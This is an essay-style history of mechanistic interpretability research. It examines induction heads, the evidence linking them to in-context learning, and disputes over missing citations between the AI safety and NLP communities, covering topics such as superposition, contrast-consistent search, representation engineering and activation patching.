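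The team later found a programming error in the diagram showing which heads read from which. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit can therefore involve more than two heads, even in a two-layer model.

### Linking induction heads to in-context learning

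In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues made the much broader proposal that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* covered 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and make that token more likely to come next. Researchers could use this definition to look for induction heads in large models whose weights they could not interpret, but a head can meet it without the two-head mechanism.

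To measure in-context learning, they used a simple score:

score = (average loss on the 500th token) − (average loss on the 50th token)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. A difference of 0.4 means this probability is typically about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The score covers every benefit of the additional text, including knowledge of its topic. It also measures something different from few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

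In-context learning improved suddenly. Early in training, usually between one and five billion tokens, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models had neither the bump nor induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, a term earlier researchers had used for other abrupt changes in models.

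"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" illustrates the phase change with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After the change, a model got better at completing later occurrences of the name "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so an induction head would wrongly predict it again.

### The six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence separately for small models without MLPs, small models with MLPs, and large models. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, they gave these ratings:

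| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning develop together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
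| 4. Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| 5. The mechanism explains why they should help | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
| 6. Small and large models develop similarly | No rating | No rating | Analogy |

They considered the case stronger for the more modest claim that induction heads contribute something. They rated the evidence for it as strong and causal in both groups of small models, and as medium, correlational and mechanistic in large ones.

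The architectural experiment in the second line of evidence tested the composition theory neatly. If two layers are necessary only because the key has to contain the previous token, then supplying that token by other means should make one layer enough. The researchers let each head mix the key at every position with the key before it:

k_j(new) = a · k_j + (1 − a) · k_(j−1)

The model learned the mixing share a during training. With this design, one-layer models also went through the phase change, and two-layer models did so earlier. Like the neural cache, the design has the one-step offset built in, but the model still has to learn the matching and copying during training.

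For the third line of evidence, the researchers ablated, or removed, one head at a time and measured the effect. They first ran the model normally and saved all the attention weights, then ran it again with the head's output set to zero but the saved weights kept in place. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

The results were harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can disrupt neurons that rely on its output for other reasons. In one six-layer model, removing a particular induction head had the opposite effect on the score. The team did not run ablations on its full-scale models, where they would have required much more computation.

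The fourth line of evidence comes from three heads in the 40-layer model. All three met the behavioural definition, but one also helped translate between English, French and German, and another matched abstract patterns. In the pattern test, each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by the number for that combination. About 65 percent of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. The translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.89 for a head that mostly copied literally. The examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but three chosen heads can't show how common it is.

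The last two arguments extend the results from small models. The fifth is that a mechanism that finds similar contexts and copies what followed must help at least sometimes, and could do more if it compared meanings instead of exact tokens. The sixth is that large models go through the same phase change and have nearly the same score, so the simplest explanation is that they use the same mechanism.

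Olsson and colleagues also described the main alternative, that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in general. In that case, induction heads and other useful circuits would form together, and the other circuits could be responsible for much of the improvement in large models. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, too few to tell precisely what came first. In their abstract, they therefore claim causal evidence for small attention-only models and only correlational evidence for larger models with MLPs.

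The constant score is also less reassuring than it looks. Large models predict better than small ones throughout a text, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, which a score starting at the 50th token doesn't measure.

### What the two papers cited

Elhage and colleagues did discuss earlier studies of attention heads. They wrote that their work "follows the lead of several previous papers", and traced the practice of inspecting attention patterns to visualisations by Llion Jones. They also mentioned research linking heads to grammar, and the debate in NLP about whether attention weights explain a model's output. For the wider literature on BERT, they referred readers to a review by Rogers and colleagues.

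"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" presents its goal as the main difference from earlier studies. Those studies had mostly described attention patterns, whereas the paper aimed to explain a model's computation from input to output. It also credits Dong and colleagues with having already derived the same expansion of a transformer into separate paths.

In their own related-work section, Olsson and colleagues referred back to this discussion instead of repeating it. They concentrated on in-context learning, training dynamics and abrupt changes in models. Their 51 references are very uneven in their coverage of the earlier research on copying and attention heads:

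| Earlier work | Cited in 2022? | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisations of attention by Jones and by Vig | Yes | Analysis of attention heads |
| Clark and colleagues; Voita and colleagues | Yes | Analysis of attention heads, and previous-token heads in many models |
| Htut and colleagues on grammar in BERT's heads | Yes | Analysis of attention heads |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | No | |
| Attention in recurrent translation and speech models | Yes | Attention patterns that resemble induction |
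| The cache model of Kuhn and de Mori | No | |
| Neural Turing Machines | No | |
| Pointer networks, CopyNet and the pointer sentinel | No | |
| The neural cache of Grave and colleagues | No | |
| Khandelwal and colleagues on how LSTMs use context | No | |

The charge that the team ignored NLP's work on attention heads is therefore wrong. The 2022 paper omits Kovaleva's study, but it cites comparable ones and openly relies on earlier work to establish that previous-token heads exist. However, it cites none of the earlier work on models with copy mechanisms.

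Olsson and colleagues made an observation similar to the one that had led to pointer networks, but they did not cite this literature. They noticed that translation and speech models attend to the word or sound they are about to render, much as an induction head attends to the token it is about to predict. They wrote that they knew of nothing "quite so general" as their translating head.

The neural cache is the most relevant omission. Olsson and colleagues described an induction head as a kind of nearest-neighbour search that finds the most similar earlier context in the text and predicts what came next. The neural cache does the same with stored hidden states. A comparison would have shown readers that the rule was already known and that the discovery was how a transformer carries it out.

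Some of the omitted results also bear on the experiments. Grave and colleagues had found that a cache can make predictions worse when the right word has not appeared before, as happened with "Mrs Potter". Khandelwal and colleagues had separated copying from the benefit of knowing a text's topic, which the in-context learning score combines. A similar comparison between repeated and new words would have helped show how much of the 0.4 came from copying in large models. The lack of this comparison doesn't undermine the ablations in small models, where the researchers tested the heads themselves.

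### Did the work explain pairs of heads?

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the safety community's unfamiliarity with earlier research, but they credit the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact and say it excited NLP researchers.

The evidence supports the claims about induction heads in small attention-only models. The formula for K-composition specifies what the first head supplies and how the second uses it, and the matrices have the predicted properties. The modified one-layer models confirm another prediction.

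The ablations by Olsson and colleagues add less to this claim than one might expect. The researchers kept the saved attention weights fixed, so removing a previous-token head did not change where an induction head attended. The main ablation results therefore show the effect of each head's direct output, not how one head depends on another.

An independent replication tested the pair more directly. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had found the same arrangement in two-layer attention-only transformers. The group replaced each head's attention with an idealised rule and measured how much of the loss from removing the head this made up for:

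| Replacement | Share of the loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head: always attend to the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head: attend to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token | About 65% |
| Induction head: also allow for matches of two tokens in a row | About 75% |

The simple description is almost exact for the first head but leaves out about a quarter of what the second one does. Approximate matches may account for part of that quarter. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a further test in a model with two layers of eight heads each. The researchers wrote their explanation as a version of the model's computation that left out every connection they believed didn't matter.

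The claim about pairs is much less secure for large models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, but he used the behavioural definition, which two models can meet in different ways. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The later head then moves one position forward. The Neural Turing Machine had worked in much the same way.

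Saphra and Wiegreffe describe induction heads as some heads finding the earlier A and others attending to what follows. This fits the second mechanism better than the first. They also point out that induction heads explain only one part of how the model gets from input to output. A complete explanation would have to include how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns the copied information into a prediction.

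### How later research changed the picture

Olsson and colleagues had shown when induction heads form but not why they appear so abruptly. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and colleagues investigated this by training small transformers on artificial data while holding chosen activations fixed. They found that three smaller circuits have to develop and interact before an induction head works, and that a model can have several induction heads whose effects add up. This supports the idea that the sudden change comes from several parts combining.

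Research on larger models has given less support to the proposal that induction heads explain most in-context learning. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared them with function vector heads, whose output represents the task shared by the examples in a prompt. Across 12 language models, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction may help a model learn a more abstract mechanism that later takes over.

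In the same year, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues distinguished heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. The token-level heads were essential for repeating nonsense, while the concept-level heads were responsible for tasks such as translating single words. Models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly when the token-level heads were disabled.

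These later results concern few-shot accuracy, while the 2022 measurements concern the difference in loss between two positions, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But the later results weaken the argument from small models to large ones. The three heads from the 40-layer model had already suggested that some heads do more than literal copying, and the later studies indicate that literal copying and more abstract learning can depend on different heads.

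Attention heads that attend to a match don't always copy it. Olsson and colleagues noticed that some heads in their larger models attend to the right place but make the model less likely to predict the token there. In GPT-2 Small, such heads mainly suppress copying, by lowering the probability of an earlier token that other parts of the model already predict. This reduces the model's overall loss.

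### How much was new

The rule and the previous-token heads were already known. The 2021 paper newly showed that an ordinary transformer learns the rule from predicting text, and that it can do so by combining heads in different layers. The 2022 paper added that induction heads appear during a visible change in training. These findings are an advance on the earlier work on copying and attention heads rather than a rediscovery of it. The idea that the same heads account for most in-context learning in large models was also new, but its authors presented it as a hypothesis, and later evidence has counted against its broadest form.

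An induction head is an ordinary attention head that has acquired a particular function, whereas pointers and caches are components that engineers add to a model, so "induction head" is not simply a new name for either. The charge of missing citations does hold. Olsson and colleagues explained well how their heads related to other attention heads, but did not cite three decades of research on the behaviour those heads produce.

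## 2022 to 2024: The accusations and the replies

The most detailed accusation came from Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who works on AI safety. In February 2023 he published *Blind Spots In AI Safety Interpretability Research* on the Alignment Forum, the fifth of twelve posts about making interpretability useful to engineers. Casper wrote that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research. He thanked Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who had co-authored some of the criticized work, for discussions and comments. In an interview about the series with the podcaster Daniel Filan, he said that safety researchers put most of their effort into basic understanding and should put more into finding and fixing faults in models.

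NLP researchers mostly complained on social media, in posts of a few sentences. Their complaints are harder to check because few of them name a paper.

### The survey behind Casper's post

Casper had recently co-written *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, mostly on methods for understanding the internal parts of neural networks. The survey divided these works into 21 subsections. Casper pointed out that only one subsection was about circuits, and that the safety community had produced a significant part of the work in only four.

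Anyone can check the 21 and the one, but the four depends on Casper's judgement of who belongs to the safety community, because Räuker and colleagues don't label papers by community. Counting subsections is also a crude measure. Two of them cover continual learning (training a network on new tasks without losing old skills), and Räuker and colleagues note that researchers in that area had not tried to make networks easier to interpret. Another three describe obstacles, such as polysemantic neurons, rather than methods. The count does show that plenty of relevant research existed outside the safety community, but finding out whether anyone repeated it would require comparing particular papers.

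### Circuit analysis and program synthesis

Casper divided circuit analysis into two steps, proposing an algorithm that the network might be running and then testing whether the network runs it. The first step resembles several older fields of computer science. Program synthesis and program induction look for a program that meets a specification or reproduces given inputs and outputs, while programming language translation converts existing code into another language. All of these were hard to scale up, and Casper expected the same of circuit analysis. Other researchers had already begun to convert networks automatically into decision trees, short programs or symbolic graphs, and Casper thought some of them were outpacing the safety community at its own goal.

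One commenter replied that the connection was possible but far from obvious. The commenter thought it might be reasonable to advise circuits researchers to read more about program synthesis, but called "reinventing" and "renaming" far too strong. The commenter also defended research on toy problems, saying it had led to useful theories in many sciences. Casper accepted the general point but saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering after six years of circuits research.

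The commenter is right about the accusation. A synthesised program only has to give the right outputs, whereas a circuit explanation has to describe the steps the network takes. Suppose a network computes the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. A loop and the formula n(n + 1)/2 are both correct programs, but at most one of them describes what the network does. Translation is a closer comparison, since it starts from the structure of the original. Even so, Casper named no published result that circuits researchers had repeated. Räuker and colleagues made the same connection more modestly, suggesting that mechanistic interpretability could borrow techniques from program synthesis to generate and check hypotheses. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that anything was rediscovered.

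Casper also warned about the reliability of a method some researchers used to look for explanations. They deleted parts of a network until only those needed for a task remained, which is a form of network compression. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues had shown that a network with random weights can perform a task if one removes the weights that get in the way. A subnetwork that performs a task may therefore be a product of the deleting. When a commenter asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't generalise, Casper conceded that it might, but repeated that a subnetwork may behave differently in isolation than it does inside the full network. This is a real risk, though Casper didn't name a finding that it overturns.

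Another commenter, who strongly supported the post, suggested causal scrubbing as a further case. Redwood Research had used this method to test its explanation of induction heads, and it seemed to the commenter to be closely related to earlier work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. That work examines whether the parts of a simple explanation have the same causal effects as the corresponding parts of the network. The commenter admitted to not having looked closely.

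A critic of the post argued that reframing and reinventing are valuable and that Casper had caricatured the case for them. Casper asked what that case was. One answer is that a new description can make an old idea usable in a new setting, as the circuits researchers' account of superposition arguably did. But this justifies only the new description, since researchers can describe an old idea in new terms and still cite the people who had it first.

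### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's longest argument concerned polysemanticity and superposition. Casper traced "entanglement", the established term for factors mixed together across neurons, to the review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, and noted that research on disentanglement had since grown large enough to need its own survey. Casper concluded that two groups were working on the same problem under different names, and that much of the safety community's work was less novel than it looked. According to Casper, *Feature Visualization* ignored the entanglement literature in 2017, and *Zoom In* mentioned it in 2020 without a citation.

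*Toy Models of Superposition* had offered an answer five months before the post. Elhage and colleagues described disentanglement research as an attempt to impose a basis, or set of meaningful axes, on image generators' internal codes, which often have no preferred axes otherwise. The superposition hypothesis applies to a network that already has natural axes, its neurons, and explains why they don't match the features.

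Casper's own survey, written with Räuker and colleagues, supports this distinction. They define the goal of disentanglement as a closer one-to-one correspondence between neurons and concepts, which is impossible when features outnumber neurons. They cite *Toy Models of Superposition* for a different point, that networks seem to represent more concepts than their layers have independent directions. They also call entanglement a generalisation of polysemanticity from neurons to layers, which is a weaker claim than Casper's that the two are the same. And they treat the question of how and why polysemantic neurons form as open, which implies that disentanglement researchers had not already answered it.

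The charge of renaming therefore holds much better for polysemanticity than for superposition. A neuron that responds to both the lighting and the angle of a face is polysemantic in the newer vocabulary and a sign of entanglement in the older one. Superposition means having more features than dimensions, a separate condition that the term "entanglement" doesn't specify. The charge of missing citations holds against the 2017 and 2020 articles, if Casper described them correctly, but much less against *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Casper said discussed related work much more thoroughly.

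The older literature also contained a result that would have helped. Räuker and colleagues report that researchers had proved unsupervised disentanglement impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. The theorem suggests that some such assumption is unavoidable, so a method's success depends on whether its assumption is true of the model.

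Some later researchers use both "superposition" and "disentanglement". *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), for example, describes training pairs of toy networks that stored features in different arrangements, then using sparse autoencoders to "disentangle" them. It uses "superposition" for the condition and "disentanglement" for its remedy, which is clearer than treating the two as opposites or synonyms.

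### Softmax linear units and lateral inhibition

Casper's next example was a method for making neurons easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that determines how strongly each neuron in an MLP responds. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on LessWrong, gives the new function as

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight, so neurons in the same layer compete. Suppose four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The first has a weight of about 0.95 and an output of about 3.8. If all four inputs are 2, the input vector has the same length, but each neuron has a weight of 0.25 and an output of only 0.5. The function favours representing a feature with one strongly active neuron over spreading it across several.

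Casper pointed out that competition between neighbouring neurons has long been known as lateral inhibition, and that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, already used a form of it. Räuker and colleagues list softmax linear units alongside earlier examples by Cao and colleagues (2018) and by Krotov and Hopfield (2019). Elsewhere they mention a 2021 paper by Eigen and Sadovnik, which may be the closest precedent because it used lateral inhibition to make networks more interpretable and harder to fool.

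The main claim in the abstract of *Softmax Linear Units* is an experimental result, which gives the paper a partial defence. The new function substantially increased the share of MLP neurons that people found interpretable in randomised, blinded tests, with little or no loss of performance. Earlier vision networks with competing neurons don't establish this for transformers. The term "softmax linear unit" also refers to one particular function, so it isn't a new name for lateral inhibition. Casper's narrower complaint was that the related-work discussion barely engaged with such precedents, which made the technique look more novel than it was. If that is accurate, the paper has a citation gap, but this doesn't undermine its experimental result.

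### Contrast-consistent search and probing

The charge that is easiest to check concerns a method for finding out what a language model represents as true, even when its output is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search (CCS). For every yes-no question, they wrote one statement with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average of each group, so that the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" would not dominate. They then trained a small linear classifier that gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by minimising

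loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises indecision, because assigning 0.5 to everything would also make the first term zero. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The training does not use the correct answers.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were 67.2 percent accurate, and a classifier trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues placed absurdly wrong answers before the questions to mislead the models, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS was still 83.8 percent accurate on that model.

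Casper's main objection was that the method was a form of probing. Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name, and "self-supervised" a better description than "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs of opposite statements, but called these terminology points nitpicks. The more serious complaint was that the paper didn't engage with the probing literature, although Hoyt and Owen, among others, had already used probes without labels in 2021.

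The paper's text and references confirm this. Burns and colleagues repeatedly call their classifier a "probe", but their related-work section covers only prompting and truthfulness, and they cite no work on probing. The charge of renaming is weaker, because they used the established word for the classifier and gave a new name only to their way of training it. It is hard to blame the missing citations entirely on outsiders' unfamiliarity with the field, since one of the four authors, Dan Klein, is a prominent NLP researcher.

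Räuker and colleagues also misdescribed this paper, writing that Burns's team had used contrastive probing to detect deception in language models. Burns and colleagues had explicitly said that they did not test their method on lying or deception.

It is less clear whether the missing literature made the results less reliable. The loss is zero for any property that always differs between the two statements in a pair and can be read confidently by the classifier, whether or not that property is truth. Burns and colleagues removed the most obvious alternative, the words "Yes" and "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent property may not be knowledge either. Classifiers trained on correct answers are less prone to this problem, so reading older papers would not necessarily have revealed it.

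However, those papers would have suggested a comparison with untrained networks, which Zhang and Bowman had shown to be necessary in 2018 and which the main experiments don't include. Burns and colleagues did find that a classifier trained on one dataset often worked on quite different ones. This is evidence against the simplest explanations, but it doesn't replace a comparison with untrained networks.

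Later researchers connected CCS to earlier work on probes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* describes CCS as training a linear probe and cites Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's 2016 paper on probes. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also cites that paper.

### The complaints on social media

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints from six researchers about the safety community's unfamiliarity with earlier work. Their bibliography gives the wording of the posts, which sometimes helps to identify the target:

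| Critic | Complaint | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov, 2023 | A paper fails to engage with a large body of work from the past five years | *Representation Engineering*; the post tags two of its authors |
| Jacob Andreas, 2023 | It is the time of year when "we reinvent probing again" | Not stated |
| Yoav Artzi, 2023 | An ability of language models is "likely not new", given a 2014 paper | Not stated |
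| Shauli Ravfogel, 2023 | Many claims in a post had appeared before, apart from "the autoencoder bit" | Not stated |
| Michael Saxon, 2023 | Many people who study language models don't engage with the ACL literature | No particular paper |
| Tim Davidson, 2024 | The mechanistic interpretability community is rediscovering manifolds, or curved shapes, with complex topologies | No particular paper |

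Only Belinkov's complaint can be checked against an identified paper. Ravfogel's mention of an autoencoder may refer to the results Anthropic published in October 2023, but this is a guess, because other groups were also using sparse autoencoders that year. Andreas wrote "we", and the wording doesn't limit the joke to the safety community.

Some of the posts are milder than the phrases Saphra and Wiegreffe quote from them. They quote Artzi as saying "not new", but Artzi wrote "likely not new" and conceded that current models probably do it much better. Ravfogel exempted the autoencoder from the charge but suspected that many of the findings didn't need it. Davidson found the rediscovery exciting as well as concerning.

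Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite a 2023 post by the pseudonymous user @typedfemale that criticized Anthropic for not grounding its research in compressed sensing or frames. The criticism is half right about *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper's first version already used compressed sensing to derive a limit on superposition, but the connection to frames appeared only later, after a reader suggested it.

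### Representation Engineering and earlier work on probing

The paper Belinkov criticized, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), came from the Center for AI Safety and several universities. It proposed studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and contrasted this with mechanistic interpretability's focus on neurons and circuits. It called finding a concept such as honesty in these patterns "representation reading", and changing the patterns to alter the model's behaviour "representation control".

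Zou and colleagues' basic method for reading, linear artificial tomography, has three steps. The researcher designs inputs that bring out a concept, records the model's activations, and constructs a linear model from them. Räuker and colleagues break probing down into nearly the same three steps. Linear artificial tomography differs in that it places each input in a prompt that asks the model about the concept, and it normally uses no labels. CCS, which Zou and colleagues cite, had already done without labels.

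Belinkov was reacting to the version of October 2023, and the current version is a revision from March 2025. A citation in the current text therefore doesn't prove that Belinkov was wrong, because the authors may have added it later. The table shows how the related-work section of the revised version treats the most relevant precedents:

| Earlier work | Cited there? | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio on linear probes (2016) | Yes | A common tool for locating concepts |
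| Belinkov's review of probing (2022) | Yes | The same |
| Hewitt and Liang on control tasks for probes (2019) | No | |
| Elazar and colleagues on removing what a probe finds (2021) | Yes | Removal can reduce performance on selected tasks |
| Concept erasure by Ravfogel and others (2023) | Yes | Related to editing a model's knowledge |
| Giulianelli and colleagues on correcting an LSTM's states (2018) | No | |
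| Anthony Bau and colleagues on controlling neurons in translation models (2019) | No | |
| Subramani and colleagues on steering vectors (2022) | No | |
| Turner and colleagues on activation addition (2023) | Yes | Vectors that capture a concept and steer the output |

Concept erasure removes information about a concept, such as gender, from a representation. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change what the model writes. The section covers both, but mostly through papers from 2023, and it omits the study by Giulianelli and co-workers, which had combined reading and control on a small scale five years earlier. Belinkov co-authored the omitted 2019 paper on translation models, so he had a personal stake in the complaint as well as expert knowledge.

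Two statements in the revised text are more problematic than any single omission. Zou and colleagues write that their preferred view of cognition, which centres on representations, "currently has no analogue in machine learning", but NLP researchers had been studying language models through their representations for years. Later, they discuss linear probes and other ways to locate concepts, then write that these earlier works "focused primarily on vision models". The reverse is true of probing, which Räuker and colleagues found had most commonly been applied to language models, citing 13 examples.

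Belinkov's charge is therefore partly right, even about the revised paper, which cites the probing literature but hardly discusses it. The statement about machine learning is a false claim of novelty if taken literally, although the aim stated in the abstract, to "identify and characterize" an emerging area, is more modest. "Representation reading" is also largely a new name for what NLP researchers called probing.

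However, the paper contains results that none of the omitted papers has. Zou and colleagues applied reading and control to a wide range of safety topics, including honesty and power-seeking, and introduced methods for tuning a model's representations. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, they reported an improvement of 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary accuracy and better results than any earlier method.

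The new name has remained in use. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists probing among existing approaches and says that representation engineering "takes a different approach", identifying concepts by comparing a model's responses to contrasting pairs of inputs. By that criterion, CCS would also count as representation engineering, although the CCS paper calls its classifier a probe.

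### Who introduced activation patching?

The other case that can be checked concerns the origin of activation patching, a widely used technique for testing which internal states matter for a model's behaviour. A researcher records activations while the model processes one input, then inserts some of them while it processes an altered input and observes the effect (graphpatch, *What is activation patching?*).

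Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after "The capital of France is" and 0.05 after "The capital of Italy is". If inserting one activation from the first run into the second raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.65, that activation has restored (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 80 percent of the difference. Unlike ordinary probing, this intervention shows that the activation affects the output.

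In 2022 Neel Nanda published *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a popular guide that aimed to be a canonical source on the field's terminology. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda attributed activation patching to that year's ROME paper, in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located and edited facts in GPT models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique's first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in language models, and Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used it in a BlackboxNLP paper to study how models handle word meaning and negation.

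Saphra and Wiegreffe also noticed that Nanda's guide classified activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but the ROME paper, which uses it, as something else. That makes sense only if the label depends partly on who did the research. The 2020 papers were also mechanistic interpretability under either technical meaning of the term.

The charge of misattribution is correct about the guide but not about the ROME paper. Belinkov co-authored both the ROME paper and Vig's, so the ROME team almost certainly knew of the earlier work. The mistake doesn't affect whether the technique works, but it gave newcomers who relied on the guide a starting date two years too late and no reason to look for the technique's origins in NLP.

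## 2024: Explanations for the missing citations

In October 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe gave the fullest explanation so far for the missing citations. They called the split between the communities a "historical accident" that occurred when a movement whose aims were new in computer vision turned to language models without engaging the researchers already pursuing similar aims there.

On their account, machine learning in 2020 mostly meant classifying images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. The success of language models such as GPT-3 then drew many researchers, including the circuits team, from vision to language. NLP researchers had spent years linking models' behaviour to particular layers, components and directions, but the newcomers discussed their work elsewhere, so each group could misinterpret the other's absence from its discussions. Safety researchers may have assumed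 that NLP researchers stayed away from their forums for lack of interest, when many didn't know that the safety community existed.

Both authors come from NLP interpretability, but they thank Olah and Nanda for discussing the paper with them, so two prominent members of the other community had a chance to object.

The account could explain why people who had just arrived from computer vision missed research on language models. It can't explain why *Zoom In* mentioned disentanglement without a citation, because disentanglement research mostly concerned images, as did the circuits team's work at the time. It also can't explain the omission of the connectionist papers on distributed codes, which weren't NLP. "Without engaging" is too strong for the 2021 and 2022 papers on attention heads, which cited several NLP studies.

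The account also combines three explanations that need separate tests. The two communities may have published in different places, the newcomers may not have known the literature, or they may have known it and thought it irrelevant.

### Separate venues

An earlier essay, Saphra's *Against Monodomainism* (2021), offers some evidence for the divide. It argued that machine learning treats vision as its default subject and language as a special application. A Google Scholar search of papers from ICML 2020, a leading general machine learning conference, found 541 that cited CVPR, a major vision conference, and 169 that cited ACL or one of its sister conferences. MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, was mentioned in 264 ICML papers, while WikiText or the Penn Treebank was mentioned in 16.

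These searches don't correct for how many ICML papers were about images. If there were three times as many papers on vision as on language, and all of them cited their own subject properly, the ratio would look much the same. The searches also didn't single out papers by safety researchers. The count still makes it plausible that someone who followed only the general conferences in 2020 would have seen far more vision research than NLP.

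The reference lists of particular papers fit this explanation poorly. Olsson and colleagues cited Clark's study of BERT, from BlackboxNLP, and Voita's study of translation models, from the main ACL conference. They omitted pointer networks and the neural cache, which appeared at the general machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, but they also omitted some ACL papers, such as Khandelwal's study of LSTMs. Subject seems to have mattered more than venue, since they cited work on attention heads and omitted work on copying.

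Some members of the safety community had doubts about publishing at all, because a better understanding of models might help developers make them more powerful. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023) for this view, but the post is more moderate than the citation suggests. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing low-risk work widely and initially sharing work only with a few trusted people and organisations if it had a high potential to advance AI capabilities. They even considered mechanistic interpretability especially suitable for academic venues, because it overlaps with established fields.

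The people they consulted disagreed. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and opposed secrecy. Nate Soares ideally wanted a large interpretability community that shared its research internally but not with the wider world. One commenter admired Anthropic's transformer circuits work but thought publishing it had probably been harmful.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing citations. It can keep outsiders from reading safety research, but it doesn't stop safety researchers from reading or citing outside work. The papers that drew the most detailed criticism were all public.

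As an explanation, ACL's preprint policy has the same weakness, because it didn't prevent anyone from reading ACL papers, which are free online. Until ACL changed it in 2024, the policy limited authors' freedom to post and publicise papers they were submitting to ACL venues. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this discouraged safety researchers from submitting there. Michael Saxon, one of the critics on social media, also partly blamed such rules for driving early-career researchers away.

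Separate venues probably limited feedback more than they limited access to prior work. BlackboxNLP can send a paper to reviewers who know the probing literature, while a forum post gets comments from whoever reads the forum. Readers of *Toy Models of Superposition* supplied missing references, but only after the paper was out. In slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the mechanistic interpretability community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach.

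### Unfamiliarity with the literature

Many newcomers were unlikely to learn about older research from the materials they started with. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme supported by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, as a key route into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. They also point out that popular guides often begin their literature reviews in 2021 or 2022, citing a podcast interview with Nanda, Nanda's annotated list of favourite papers and a GitHub reading list by Ruizhe Li. Newcomers may use a list of favourites as a history of the field even if it wasn't meant as one.

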